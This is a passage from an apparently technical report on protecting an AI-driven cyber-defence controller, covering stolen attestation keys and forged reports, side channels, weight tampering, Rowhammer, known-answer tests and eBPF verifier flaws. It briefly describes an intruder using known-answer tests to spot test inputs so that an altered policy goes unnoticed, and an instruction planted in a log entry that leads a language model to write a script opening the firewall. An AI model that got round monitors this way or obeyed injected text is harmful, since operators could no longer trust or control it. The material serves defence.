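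Shen and Qin reached the seed in two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the secure processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), dated 12 May, calls this a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The second extracts the seed, and AMD told Shen and Qin that this stage needed no action because it depends on the first.

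That reply is correct about the dependency but does not solve the main problem. Shen and Qin point out that Milan chips cannot block an old bootloader, so an attacker with access to the firmware can install one and remove the 2021 fix. Before the second stage existed, this gained the attacker little, because old firmware could sign only as old firmware, but with the root seed the attacker can sign as an updated machine.

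Shen and Qin found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that blocks the first stage. They demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. Milan's start-up code is permanent, and the most direct repair, write protection for the fuses that hold the seed, would require new hardware. The seed is also permanent, so a buyer of a used Milan server cannot tell from its attestation evidence whether a previous owner has copied the seed.

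### Side channels and flaws in the boundary

A side channel reveals secrets through a program's effects on hardware, such as how long it runs or which memory it uses. *SGX.fail* notes that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks on nearly every kind of secure enclave. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP does not guarantee protection against them because the virtual machine shares caches with the hypervisor, which can also choose when to interrupt it and time its operations. Newer AMD processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail reads it from the memory bus.

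Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an observer can follow which parts of memory a program uses, even when the data is encrypted, because the processor sends addresses unencrypted. The observer sees only requests that the processor's cache cannot satisfy. A half-megabyte policy should fit in a server's cache, which would hide much of its work from someone who only watches. An attacker who also controls the operating system can force data out of the cache, so that later requests for it become visible.

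A simple neural network performs the same operations on every observation, so its timing should reveal little. The decoder in front of it does different work for different log entries, so its timing may reveal more. For the neural network itself, ciphertext patterns are a greater concern than timing. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, 2025 research on stealing the input data of neural networks in enclaves, and a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. In a defence controller, the input data would be alerts and the weights would be the policy. Both descriptions are second-hand, and neither establishes that the attacks would work on a defence policy.

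Other attacks break isolation through faulty hardware or firmware. CacheWarp, which Shen and Qin summarise, let a malicious hypervisor return parts of a virtual machine's memory to an earlier state. SEV-SNP's page table should prevent this, and AMD issued an update to restore the guarantee. BadAML injected code into a virtual machine through configuration tables that the launch measurement leaves out. A controller's code hash can therefore match its reference value even though the host has added unmeasured code.

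### How one stolen key produces a convincing fake

Suppose an attacker has a valid attestation key and a program that isolates healthy machines. The attacker runs the program on an ordinary computer and writes a report that describes the approved controller instead. The table shows what happens when the verifier checks the report.

| Check | What the attacker puts in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
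| Signature leads to the chip maker's root key | A signature from the stolen key | Pass |
| Nonce is the one the verifier sent | A copy of that nonce | Pass |
| Code and weight hashes match the manifest | Copies of the approved hashes | Pass |
| Firmware is current | The current version, if the stolen key can sign for it | Pass |
| Report covers the connection key | The attacker's own public key | Pass |
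| Chip is on the owner's list | The identity of the chip whose key they stole | Fail, unless that chip is listed |

Without the last check, the verifier signs a result for the attacker's public key, and every executor that relies on the verifier accepts the fake controller's commands. The server that holds the weight key also releases it to the attacker, who thereby obtains the policy. The attacker can do all this without breaking into the real controller or its enclave.

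One key is enough because the other checks test only whether the signing chip is of an accepted type. An attacker can buy a server with such a chip, extract its key in private and use the key against a network they have never physically entered. The WireTap researchers said that a stolen key allows "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

The verifier has the same weakness if it runs in an enclave and executors accept evidence from any genuine chip. An attacker could then impersonate the verifier and approve any controller. The owner should tie the verifier to particular machines too.

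### Updates, revocation and known machines

Firmware updates help when the flaw is in something that firmware controls. For example, a weak signature check in AMD processors let a local administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. AMD released a fix, and a virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active, so a verifier can reject servers without it. Vendors sometimes also repair flaws outside their threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack of this kind, for which AMD released updates in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

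If somebody knows that a key is stolen, the chip maker can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check for revoked certificates will reject it. But a stolen key makes the same signatures as before, so a careful thief may go unnoticed for a long time. On Milan, a new firmware version would give the chip a new key, but a thief with the root seed could calculate that key too, so the owner has to stop trusting the chip altogether.

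Verifiers can keep a list of approved machines and reject keys from any others. Intel suggests that platform owners use certificates to show which machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues recommend that users accept only processors in places they know to be secure. A less restrictive option is to accept any machine verified to be in a trusted cloud provider's data centre. Several blockchain projects are introducing these checks. The checks cannot detect a key stolen from an approved machine, and a location check also requires trusting whoever vouches for the location.

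### A server room, a cloud and a field device

An outsider has no opportunity to fit an interposer in the operator's own locked server room. An employee or repair technician might have one, and an employee who also administers the server could meet both conditions for TEE.fail. If the verifier accepts only the room's own machines, keys from servers elsewhere are useless. The Milan attack is more troubling here because an intruder who gains administrator rights and access to the management controller can carry it out remotely, and the seed they obtain belongs to an approved chip. An operator should avoid Milan for this job, or at least keep the management controller on a separate network with different administrators.

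In a public cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor usually houses the hardware as well. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's threat model treats this company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it houses the hardware. An enclave can still protect the controller from an intruder who breaks into the provider's management software, but not from a provider willing to attach equipment to its own servers. On Milan, even the protection against intruders is weaker if the intruder can change firmware. Where a provider rents out whole machines and lets customers replace the firmware, an earlier customer could also have copied the seed.

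When a provider's certificate hides the chip's identity, the customer cannot keep a list of approved chips. Shen and Qin add that the chip's own key protects the provider's signing key on its way to each server, so the signing key is no more secure than the chip's key. A customer who relies on the signing key needs assurance about where the servers are and which processor generation they use.

A field device, such as a roadside cabinet or a military drone, offers the least protection because an attacker may take it away and work on it undisturbed. Many such devices use processors that these experiments do not cover, but AMD's MilanLaunchy notice includes an embedded version of EPYC. The operator should assume that anyone who captures a device can eventually read its keys and policy. Each device should therefore have its own keys, and none should hold a key that unlocks the weights or signs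 commands for the whole fleet. When a device goes missing, the operator should remove it from the verifier's list at once and replace the policy on any other device that uses the same weights.

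## Detecting changes to code and model weights after start-up

Even when the hardware is sound, a start-up measurement does not show later changes to the decision code or the weights. Security engineers call the interval between taking a measurement and relying on it the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap.

The controller can narrow the gap by measuring its memory repeatedly. Suppose it does so every T seconds, and an attacker makes a change that lasts d seconds before restoring the original. If the change starts at a random moment, the probability that a measurement falls within it is

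min(1, d/T)

If measurements are 60 seconds apart, a change that lasts 6 seconds has a 10% chance of being detected. An attacker who makes ten such changes at unrelated times has a 35% chance of avoiding detection every time. A change to a defence policy can be shorter, because it only has to be in place while the policy makes one decision.

The formula is optimistic, since attackers rarely act at random. If measurements follow a fixed schedule, malware can start just after one and finish before the next. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, add that malware can watch for the verifier's request and erase itself before the measurement begins. A device can measure itself at secret, random times instead, but it must then do so very often to catch short-lived changes. The researchers worked out the overhead for a microcontroller,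 a small, cheap computer of the kind found in sensors. Hashing 4 KB of program memory takes about 3.6 million processor cycles, or half a second at 8 MHz. To catch all malware that needs a million cycles for its task, the device would have to measure itself after every million cycles of ordinary work, leaving 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of its time for its job.

### Recording the last change

The same researchers designed RATA, a small circuit that records when program memory last changed, so that the time between measurements no longer matters. It works in four steps:

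1. The circuit monitors every write to memory, whether it comes from the processor or from a device that can write to memory directly.
2. When anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved location. Software can read this location, but an attempt to write to it resets the device.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce, the device computes a keyed hash over the nonce and its program memory, including the reserved location.
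4. The verifier checks the hash and compares the stored time with the time of the last update it authorised.

Malware has to write to memory to restore the original code, and that write updates the stored time. A restart also updates this time, which exposes an attacker who reprograms the device through a cable, but the verifier then has to account for harmless restarts.

Many low-cost devices have no reliable clock, so a second version stores a nonce instead of a time. Suppose the verifier sends nonce 7 at 09:00, the circuit stores it, and the check finds program memory correct. The verifier then sends nonce 8 at 10:00. If nothing has written to program memory since 09:00, the stored value is still 7. If malware was installed and erased at 09:30, the circuit replaces the 7 with 8 when the second request arrives, and the verifier learns that something changed after 09:00, though not exactly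 when. The device must authenticate each request, because malware could otherwise submit nonce 7 itself and hide the change.

Either version of RATA added less than 5% to the logic and registers of the test processor, a Texas Instruments MSP430. Once the verifier knows what program memory contains, it can request a hash of only the 32-byte record, which is about ten times faster than hashing 4 KB.

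The stored times also help against malware that moves between devices ahead of the checks. If three sensors last changed at 08:00, 08:20 and 08:50, and the verifier sent its requests at 09:00, 09:01 and 09:02, valid answers show that all three were clean between 08:50 and 09:00. With separate snapshots, the malware could have been on another sensor during each check.

RATA would suit the simplest sensors and executors in a cyber-defence system, although its designers did not test it there. It protects only program memory. The processor on these chips cannot execute code from data memory, so malware must write to program memory to run. Weights are data, however, so RATA would cover those of a small policy only if they are kept as constants in program memory rather than loaded into working memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also exclude attackers who alter the hardware or induce faults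 in it.

### Following the path through a program

An attacker can misuse a program without changing its code. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker exploits a memory error to overwrite the stored addresses that determine where the processor continues. The processor then runs fragments of the program's own code in an order the programmer never intended. Every hash of the code still matches, and RATA's record shows no change.

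*SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) compares two defences. Control-flow integrity checks jumps on the machine and stops the program when one goes to a forbidden destination. Recent Intel and ARM processors have hardware support for it. Control-flow attestation instead sends signed evidence of the program's path to a verifier. The verifier usually detects an attack later than a local check would, but it can recognise some attacks that use only permitted jumps and investigate how they happened.

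Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation. Before deployment, the verifier works out which paths the program may take and calculates a hash for each. A tool then rewrites the program so that every branch first calls a measuring program in the secure state of an ARM processor. The measuring program updates a running hash:

H_new = H(H_old, N)

where N identifies the block of instructions that the processor has just left. As in a TPM register, the final value depends on every step and on their order. The measuring program signs this value together with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier looks for it in its list of permitted hashes.

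Loops would make that list endless, because each number of iterations produces a different hash. C-FLAT therefore hashes each distinct path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it.

Abera and colleagues tested the method on syringe pump software with 13,000 instructions and attacked it in three ways. The first attack reused code fragments to move the syringe without a request, which produced an unknown hash. The second altered the variable for the amount of liquid, and the third altered a table so that the program registered a key press that never happened. Both followed permitted paths, but the loop counts revealed them. To detect these two attacks, the verifier had to know the amount of liquid ordered and that nobody had pressed the key.

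The measurement added 1.2 seconds of computing to a 0.5 ml dose, which takes an hour at a typical rate, so the overhead was about 0.03%. The overhead would be much higher on a busy server. Abera and colleagues cite about 5 microseconds for a switch into the secure state on one ARM processor. At that rate, a program with a million branches a second would spend 5 seconds switching for every second of its own work, unless it sent its branches in batches.

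Larger programs also have too many paths to list. Thirty yes-or-no branches in a row allow 2^30 paths, or about a billion. *ScaRR* (Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, 2018) divides the path at checkpoints, such as requests to the operating system and the starts of loops. If checkpoints split the thirty branches into six groups of five, the verifier needs 6 × 2^5, or 192, entries. Each entry contains its starting and ending checkpoints and a hash of the branches between them.

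Checking short segments can miss an attack, because permitted segments can combine into a forbidden path. For example, a function called from one place might return to another place that also calls it. The verifier therefore keeps its own record of unfinished calls, known as a shadow stack, and checks every return against the most recent unfinished call.

In tests on a standard set of demanding programs, monitored machines produced between 250,000 and just over 400,000 segment measurements a second. The verifier could check 2 million a second on average, compared with at most about 30,000 branches a second in the earlier systems that Toffalini and colleagues cite. These rates don't measure how much monitoring slows the program. A million measurements took up about 80 MB, which compression reduced by over 95% on average.

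ScaRR relies on the operating system's kernel to record a program's execution path. It therefore does not protect against an administrator who controls that kernel, although a controller could use ScaRR inside a confidential virtual machine, where the kernel belongs to the controller's owner. ScaRR also does not cover programs that load new code while running.

### Learned checkers

The verifier in these systems needs a nearly complete map of the program's permitted paths. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which earlier mapping methods missed 34.9% of a program's instruction blocks on average. The paper's system, RAGE, does not need the full map. It turns a single recording of normal execution into a graph of the blocks visited and the jumps between them, then trains a small neural network on that graph. The network represents each block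 as a point in space, based on features such as how often and when the program visited it. To check a new run, the verifier measures how far each of the run's points is from the nearest point in the original recording. It raises an alarm if the largest of these distances exceeds a limit set using other normal runs.

RAGE detected all 40 attacks that the researchers ran with an established collection of exploits. They also made artificial attacks by inserting extra steps into normal recordings. The table gives the results for the artificial attacks as F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

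| Software | Code reuse with new jumps | Code reuse with normal jumps in a new order | False alarms per normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embench, 18 small programs | 98.03% | 91.01% | 3.19% |
| OpenSSL cryptography library | 97.49% | 84.42% | 5.47% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in cyber defence. At the lower of these rates, a verifier that checked every decision in the Swedish range's 30-second cycle would raise about 92 false alarms a day. An operator could use such an alarm to trigger a closer inspection, but should not let it shut down the controller. RAGE is also a learned model, so its weights need protection too.

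Ammar and colleagues find that researchers have mostly neglected how a verifier should analyse all this evidence. A compromised machine may also send none.

In a learned controller, the log decoder would benefit most from these checks because it reads text that attackers can influence. The code that signs commands is also a good candidate because it is short and should follow few paths.

### A neural vehicle controller from Vanderbilt

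Potteiger, Zhang and Koutsoukos ran an early experiment at Vanderbilt University in which they protected the code around a neural network and measured the added delay. Their paper, *Integrated Instruction Set Randomization and Control Reconfiguration for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a nine-layer network that steered a simulated car from camera images. The program that received the images had a memory error that let an attacker send a malicious image, insert their own instructions and drive the car off the road at full speed.

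The defence encoded the controller's instructions with a secret 32-bit key when the program loaded, and a translation layer decoded them as they ran. The attacker did not know the key, so decoding turned the inserted instructions into nonsense. The processor reported an invalid instruction, and the system switched to a backup controller.

Over 1,000 runs, the protection raised the average time for a steering decision from 38.5 to 42.9 milliseconds, an increase of 11%. The longest time rose from 41.74 to 54.32 milliseconds. In 100 attacks, the backup took control an average of 10.21 milliseconds after detection.

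The controller had to make a decision every 100 milliseconds, so the ordinary delay was acceptable. If an attack were detected at the end of a calculation and the backup had to repeat it, the average times would add up to 42.9 + 10.2 + 42.9 = 96 milliseconds, leaving only 4 milliseconds to spare. With the longest calculation times, the car would miss a deadline. A network controller that decides every 30 seconds has far more time.

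A simple 32-bit code is weak by current standards. *Integrated moving target defense and control reconfiguration for securing Cyber-Physical systems* (2020), by the same researchers, replaces it with AES-256 encryption and shuffles the program's layout in memory to hinder code-reuse attacks. The timings above are for the simpler version. Neither version would react to altered weights, because weights are not instructions and cannot cause an invalid-instruction error.

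### Altered weights on an unaltered path

Control-flow attestation covers a neural policy poorly because most of the policy's behaviour is in its weights. Suppose a very small policy receives two signs of attack, x₁ and x₂, and scores two actions:

isolate = 2x₁ + x₂

wait = x₁ + x₂

When both signs are present, "isolate" scores 3 and "wait" scores 2, so the policy isolates the machine. If an attacker changes the weight of 2 in the "isolate" score to 0, "isolate" scores 1 and the policy waits. The program still performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order. Only the final choice differs, and the verifier has to permit both outcomes because a sound policy often waits.

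The syringe pump's verifier could compare the loop count with the ordered dose, but a verifier for a defence policy has no such order to check against, because the policy is meant to work out the right command itself.

Ammar and colleagues describe schemes that also record a program's data inputs, which is a form of data-flow attestation. This record would show the verifier which observation the policy received, but the verifier would still need the approved weights to calculate whether "wait" was the right answer. Data-flow integrity is a local check on which instructions may change which data. It could stop a faulty decoder from overwriting a weight, but a fault in a memory chip can change a weight without any instruction writing to it.

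### Hashing the weights again

A controller can check its weights directly by hashing them at intervals and comparing the result with the approved hash. Larger models take longer to hash. The table assumes the controller can hash 1 GB a second.

| | 10 MB policy | 10 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one complete hash | 10 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| Share of a 30-second decision cycle | 0.03% | 33% |
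| Share of a 5-second decision cycle | 0.2% | Does not fit |

It is therefore practical to hash a small policy before every decision and again before the controller signs the command. To evade both checks, an attacker would have to change the weights after the first hash and restore them before the second.

For the large model, the owner could divide the file into 100 blocks of 100 MB and put a hash of each in the signed manifest. Checking one block per 30-second cycle would take a tenth of a second, and a full pass would take 50 minutes. A lasting change to one block would go unnoticed for 25 minutes on average, during which the controller would make about 50 decisions. If an attacker changed one block for a single cycle, the chance of detection would be 1%. The controller should check the blocks in a random order and keep that order secret, so that the attacker cannot restore each block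 just before its turn.

The hashing code also needs protection, because an intruder who takes over the program that hashes the weights can make it report the approved value. Inside a confidential virtual machine, the kernel could do the hashing while the decoder runs as a separate process without access to the weights. An intruder who exploited the decoder would then also have to break into the kernel to alter the weights or the check.

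Permanent read-only memory would prevent changes, which is better than detecting them. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues reject it for program code because it makes software updates impossible. The objection is at least as strong for a policy that needs retraining whenever the network changes. A more practical measure is to load the weights and then have the operating system mark the memory that holds them as read-only. A stray write from the decoder would then cause an error instead of changing the policy. This does not stop an intruder who controls the operating system, and it is of no use for a controller that learns while it defends.

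### Memory faults

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring cells and flips stored bits. An attacker can use it to change model weights that they have no permission to write to.

One flipped bit can have a large or a negligible effect, depending on its position. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which set the number's scale. Flipping the highest of those five bits changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768, while flipping the lowest of all 16 bits changes it to about 0.5005.

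*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, and it reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. A loss that large would make a defence policy useless, but operators would probably notice it. The result does not show that an attacker can flip exactly the bits needed to make a policy ignore one server. The result also does not transfer directly to the H100 and B200, which use a different type of memory.

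Random faults do much less harm on average. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of the language model Phi and tested it on 13 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 63.97 with one flipped bit and 61.92 with two in the same weight. These averages are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can work out which bits matter most.

The main hardware defence is error-correcting memory (ECC). It stores check bits with each group of data bits, which typically let it correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. According to *GPUThor* (2026), four earlier Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors flipped only tens of bits in each memory bank, and switching on ECC was enough to stop them. One of the four, GPUBreach, had altered the tables that control memory access and gained control of the whole system. *GPUThor* presents a stronger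 attack aimed at processors with ECC. Operators should still switch ECC on but no longer rely on it alone.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory cannot detect changes that an intruder makes to the weights through software, because the hardware calculates new check bits for whatever the software writes. Comparing a hash of the weights with a known-good hash would detect both these changes and lasting memory faults.

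Software can also check for faults. *LM-Fix* (2025) detects flipped bits in language models while they run and helps the models recover. In its best configuration, it found up to 99% of single flipped bits and nearly all faults involving more than two. It slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7% and increased their memory use by 1.9% to 5%. Missing 1% of single-bit faults is acceptable if the faults are accidental, but an attacker who can test attacks on a private copy may be able to find flips that escape detection.

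### Test inputs with known answers

An operator can also give the policy a test observation and compare its answer with the approved version's known answer. This tests the weights and the calculation together, so it can expose a faulty processor or altered decision code that a hash of the weights would miss.

Detection depends on how often the altered policy behaves differently. If it gives a different command for a fraction f of possible test inputs, the probability that N randomly chosen tests all miss the change is

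(1 − f)^N

If an altered policy differs from the original on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss the change 37% of the time, and 500 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. If it differs on only one input in a million, 500 tests have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the change. An attacker who wants the controller to ignore one server under rare conditions would make such a change.

The test is more sensitive if it compares every action's score instead of only the chosen command. In the two-action example, changing the weight from 2 to 1.9 lowers the score for "isolate" from 3 to 2.9. The policy still isolates the machine, so the change shows only in the score. The comparison needs a small tolerance because results on graphics processors can vary slightly. An attacker may be able to hide small changes within that tolerance.

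Test inputs also have to look like real observations. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the decision code could recognise a test, answer it with an untouched copy of the policy and use the altered copy for everything else. The operator should mix tests with normal traffic and change them often. The controller must have no way to distinguish tests from real inputs, so a component outside it has to block the commands that tests produce. Without that block, a test that simulated an attack on the mail server could make the executors shut down the real server.

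## Checking code that is generated while the system runs

Hashes and known answers work only for code and weights that somebody has already approved, and code generated at runtime has no approved version. A controller that wrote its own traffic filters or repair scripts would produce new programs every day, and its executors would have only seconds to check each one. Most evidence on such checks comes from Linux kernel extensions and web browser compilers, not from learned defence.

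### Where the code comes from

A cyber-defence system can generate code in at least six ways.

- Packet filters are small programs that run on every packet. A firewall may compile one from a rule such as "drop traffic from this address".
- eBPF programs (the name comes from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter") run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and an administrator can load them without restarting the machine. Lim and Han (2024), in *SafeBPF*, list load balancing, performance monitoring, tracing and security among their uses.
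- Just-in-time (JIT) compilers translate a program into processor instructions while it runs. Linux uses one for eBPF, and browsers use them for JavaScript.
- Automatic patches change the code of a vulnerable service, perhaps before its vendor has a fix.
- Language models can write scripts, for example a list of commands to clean up one infected machine.
- Some defences rewrite a program to frustrate attackers, as the Vanderbilt researchers did when they encoded their car controller's instructions with a secret key.

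### Why a list of approved hashes fails

The simplest useful filter blocks one address on one port. IPv4 has 2^32 addresses, and each has 2^16 ports, so there are 2^48 such filters, or about 281 trillion. A list of their hashes at 32 bytes each would fill about 9 million gigabytes. Even if an operator could store the list, it would be useless because it would also approve the filter that blocks the company's login server. Compilation multiplies the number of versions further, since a JIT compiler may insert memory addresses that differ between machines or from one start to the next.

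An operator can sometimes avoid generating code. eBPF programs can read maps, which are tables that they share with each other and with ordinary software. A fixed filter could look up each packet's address in a map of blocked addresses, and the controller would change only the map. The filter would then have a reference value like any other program. However, a hash of the filter's code would not cover the map, where the controller's bad decisions would appear. A fixed filter also cannot respond to an attack that its programmer did not foresee, so some systems will still need new code.

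### Attesting the generator and signing its output

If nobody can approve the output in advance, the operator can approve the program that produces it. The generator runs in an enclave, and the attestation verifier checks its measurement. For every program it produces, the generator adds a record to a log:

(sequence number, hash of the input, hash of the output)

Chaining the records together, as a TPM chains measurements, prevents an administrator from removing one later without detection. An auditor who has the inputs can run the same generator again and compare the results. This works for a conventional compiler that gives the same output for the same input, but a language model generates text partly at random, so the auditor may get a different script.

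The log helps only after the code has run, and attestation does not show how the generator will respond to a hostile input. If an intruder plants an instruction in a log entry, an unaltered language model could follow it and write a script that opens the firewall. The attestation would still be valid, and the log would accurately record both the planted text and the script.

JITGuard, a research design from 2017, put a JavaScript engine's JIT compiler in an SGX enclave. The compiler wrote its output to a memory region outside the enclave, where the code then ran, and kept the region's location secret. An attacker who had exploited another part of the same program therefore could not find the code to alter it. This would not hide the code from an administrator, who controls the tables that map memory.

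The generator can also sign each program it produces, and an executor can refuse to load anything without a valid signature. This stops an intruder on the network from substituting their own filter. Signed programs need the same protection against reuse as signed commands, or an attacker could reload an old filter.

Signing eBPF programs is awkward because a loader changes the file before the kernel receives it, for example by filling in references to maps, so a signature on the original file would no longer match. Linux 6.18, released in late 2025, added a way for the kernel to check a signature when it loads a program. The signature covers a small loading program and a hash of the data it needs, and this program makes the final changes inside the kernel. An operator who wants the kernel to refuse unsigned programs has to set a separate security policy.

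Lim and Han argue that signing a program does not replace inspecting it. They discuss a proposal to drop Linux's own check of eBPF programs and rely on a compiler for Rust, a memory-safe language. Under this proposal, the kernel could no longer examine a program for itself, so it would have to accept whatever a trusted party had signed. They note that attackers have already exploited a similar signing scheme for device drivers.

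### Memory that is never writable and executable at once

An attacker may skip the generator and write instructions directly into the memory where compiled code runs. The usual defence is a rule called W⊕X, short for "write xor execute", under which software may write to a page of memory or execute it, but never both at once. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, describes how a small JavaScript engine follows the rule:

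1. The compiler prepares the code in ordinary memory.
2. The engine requests new pages that it can write to but not execute.
3. It copies the code into them.
4. It asks the operating system to make the pages executable and no longer writable.

The engine never makes those pages writable again. If it needs different code, it compiles a new copy elsewhere.

The rule limits when the pages can be written to but does not check what the compiler writes there, so an attacker who alters the compiler's working data before the third step can get harmful code installed in the normal way. W⊕X also does not prevent code-reuse attacks. The operating system enforces the rule, so an attacker with administrator rights can switch it off.

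### An eBPF program from source to execution

Another approach is to check the program itself against fixed rules. Linux does this for every eBPF program with the eBPF verifier, which is separate from the verifier in remote attestation. Suppose a controller has to make a gateway drop packets from an infected laptop.

1. The controller writes a short program in C. The program reads each packet's source address and returns "drop" if it matches the laptop's address, or "pass" if it does not.
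2. A compiler such as Clang turns the source into eBPF bytecode, a simple instruction set that is the same on every kind of processor.
3. A loader creates any maps the program needs and submits the bytecode to the kernel.
4. The eBPF verifier examines the bytecode in two passes. The first follows the possible paths through the program and rejects unreachable instructions, jumps outside the program and loops without a limit. It also rejects programs that are too large: the limit is 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and 1 million for privileged ones. The second pass simulates the program and tracks what each register may contain.
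5. The JIT compiler translates the approved bytecode into instructions for the machine's processor, and the kernel marks the result as read-only.
6. The kernel attaches the program to a hook, here the point where packets arrive from the network card. The program then runs on each packet. It can call a limited set of kernel routines called helper functions.

The simulation catches most memory errors. On an Ethernet network, the source address usually occupies bytes 26 to 29 of a packet, counting from zero, so the program must check that the packet is at least 30 bytes long before reading the address. Without this check, the verifier cannot establish that the read stays inside the packet, and it rejects the program.

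The verifier sometimes rejects sound programs too. Lim and Han explain that some compiler optimisations produce correct bytecode that breaks the verifier's restrictions. A controller that writes filters during an attack therefore needs a fallback, such as a tested filter that blocks a wider range of traffic.

Rules of this kind are much harder to write for a general script, because one line of a shell script can start any program on the machine, whereas an eBPF filter can do little besides read data and call helper functions. An operator could make the language model choose from a short list of approved operations, such as "stop process" and "delete file", and have fixed code carry them out. The checker would then have only a small language to check, but the model might not be able to express an unusual repair. Automatic patches need tests as well as rules, because a patch that closes a vulnerability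 can also break the service.

### Where the eBPF pipeline fails

The verifier is itself a large program with bugs. Lim and Han counted 5,245 lines in its source code in March 2019 and 15,274 in May 2024. One error that could let an unsafe program pass affected a type of pointer holding either the address of a block of memory or, if the kernel had none available, zero.

1. The program requests a block and receives the pointer in register r0.
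2. It copies r0 to r1 and adds 1 to r1. The verifier should reject arithmetic on a pointer that may be zero, but its programmers had not added this newer type to the list.
3. The program continues along the path where r0 is zero. The verifier now records r1 as zero too, although it really contains 1.

The program can then multiply r1 by 5,000. The verifier still records the result as zero, so it treats adding that result to a valid pointer as safe. The addition actually moves the pointer 5,000 bytes, possibly into kernel memory. This example is simplified, but an attacker could use the real flaw, CVE-2022-23222, to read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

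In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) investigated how common such flaws are and where they occur. They collected 11,388 records dated 2016 to 2025 from fixes in the kernel's code history, reports from the automated testing service syzbot, and the public vulnerability database. Scripts sorted the records by their connection to eBPF, and two researchers reviewed the uncertain ones. After merging records linked to the same fix, the team had 2,766 cases, of which 2,439 came from kernel fixes, 197 from the vulnerability database and 130 from syzbot.

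Manual checks of random samples of 600 confirmed 94.3% of the scripts' decisions and 96.7% of the entries in the final dataset. The total is still much larger than the number of publicly recognised vulnerabilities. Many of the kernel fixes may have repaired ordinary bugs that no attacker could have used, so the study is better evidence of where eBPF code fails than of how often attackers can break it.

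Chen and colleagues then studied the causes of 642 cases, drawn from the more common categories of flaw.

| Part that failed | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime: kernel code that supports the program as it runs | 420 | 65.4% |
| eBPF verifier | 114 | 17.8% |
| JIT compiler | 54 | 8.4% |
| Tools outside the kernel | 43 | 6.7% |
| Mismatches between parts | 11 | 1.7% |

The paper gives two counts of runtime flaws for the whole dataset, 1,851 and 1,577. Each has a different total, so runtime flaws make up about 67% of the total on one count and 71% on the other.

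The verifier cannot prevent most runtime flaws because they are in the kernel, not in the program it examines. The largest group, 135 of the 642 cases, involved timing and locks. In one of them, an eBPF program could delete an entry from a map during a hardware interrupt. The kernel's lock did not allow for this, so two processor cores could wait for each other forever. On a firewall, such a fault could stop all traffic even though the filter had passed every check.

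Errors in the JIT compiler are rarer, but they invalidate a check that has already succeeded. On LoongArch, a Chinese processor design, the compiler followed certain function calls with an instruction that overwrote the correct result. A program the verifier had approved could then read from the wrong address.

Automated testing finds only some of these problems. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, the tool behind syzbot, on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours. It executed about 140 million test inputs and kept the 4,165 that reached new parts of the kernel. Only 642 of those tried to load an eBPF program, and only 368 passed the verifier. The run covered 47% of the verifier's main file and 53% of the main JIT file for Intel-type processors, but found no flaw in either. It produced three kinds of crash with a single cause, while the dataset contains 514 known cases for that version of Linux. The result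 suggests that an operator should not take three days of testing without a detected flaw as evidence that the pipeline is sound, though a longer run or a more specialised tool might do better.

### Confining the program

A sandbox limits the damage when a harmful program passes the checks. Lim and Han built SafeBPF, which gives each eBPF program its own area of kernel memory and restricts its reads and writes to that area and the program's maps. They tried two ways of enforcing this restriction.

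The software version changes the address in every read and write. For an area that starts at a suitable multiple of its own size, the change amounts to

new address = start + (requested address mod size)

Suppose the area begins at address 10,240 and is 2,048 bytes long. If a program requests address 20,000, the remainder after dividing by 2,048 is 1,568. Adding this to 10,240 gives address 11,808, which is inside the area, and the program gets that address instead. The same calculation leaves an address unchanged if it is already inside the area.

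The hardware version uses the Memory Tagging Extension, a feature of newer ARM processors. It attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and another to each pointer, and the processor raises an error if the two differ. The sandbox has a different tag from the rest of the kernel.

In the software version, a faulty filter keeps running on the wrong data and nobody is warned. The hardware version detects the violation but halts the whole kernel. Halting is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it would let an attacker who can provoke a violation take a firewall offline. A defence system would need to unload the filter and keep the machine running.

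The hardware version of SafeBPF reduced the throughput of two web servers, Apache and Nginx, by 0% to 4%, and its overhead in network tests was 0% to 7%. Lim and Han had no suitable machine with memory tagging, so they simulated the overhead of tagging with extra instructions and probably overestimated it. The overhead grew to 12% with 80 copies of one program attached, far more copies than most servers would use.

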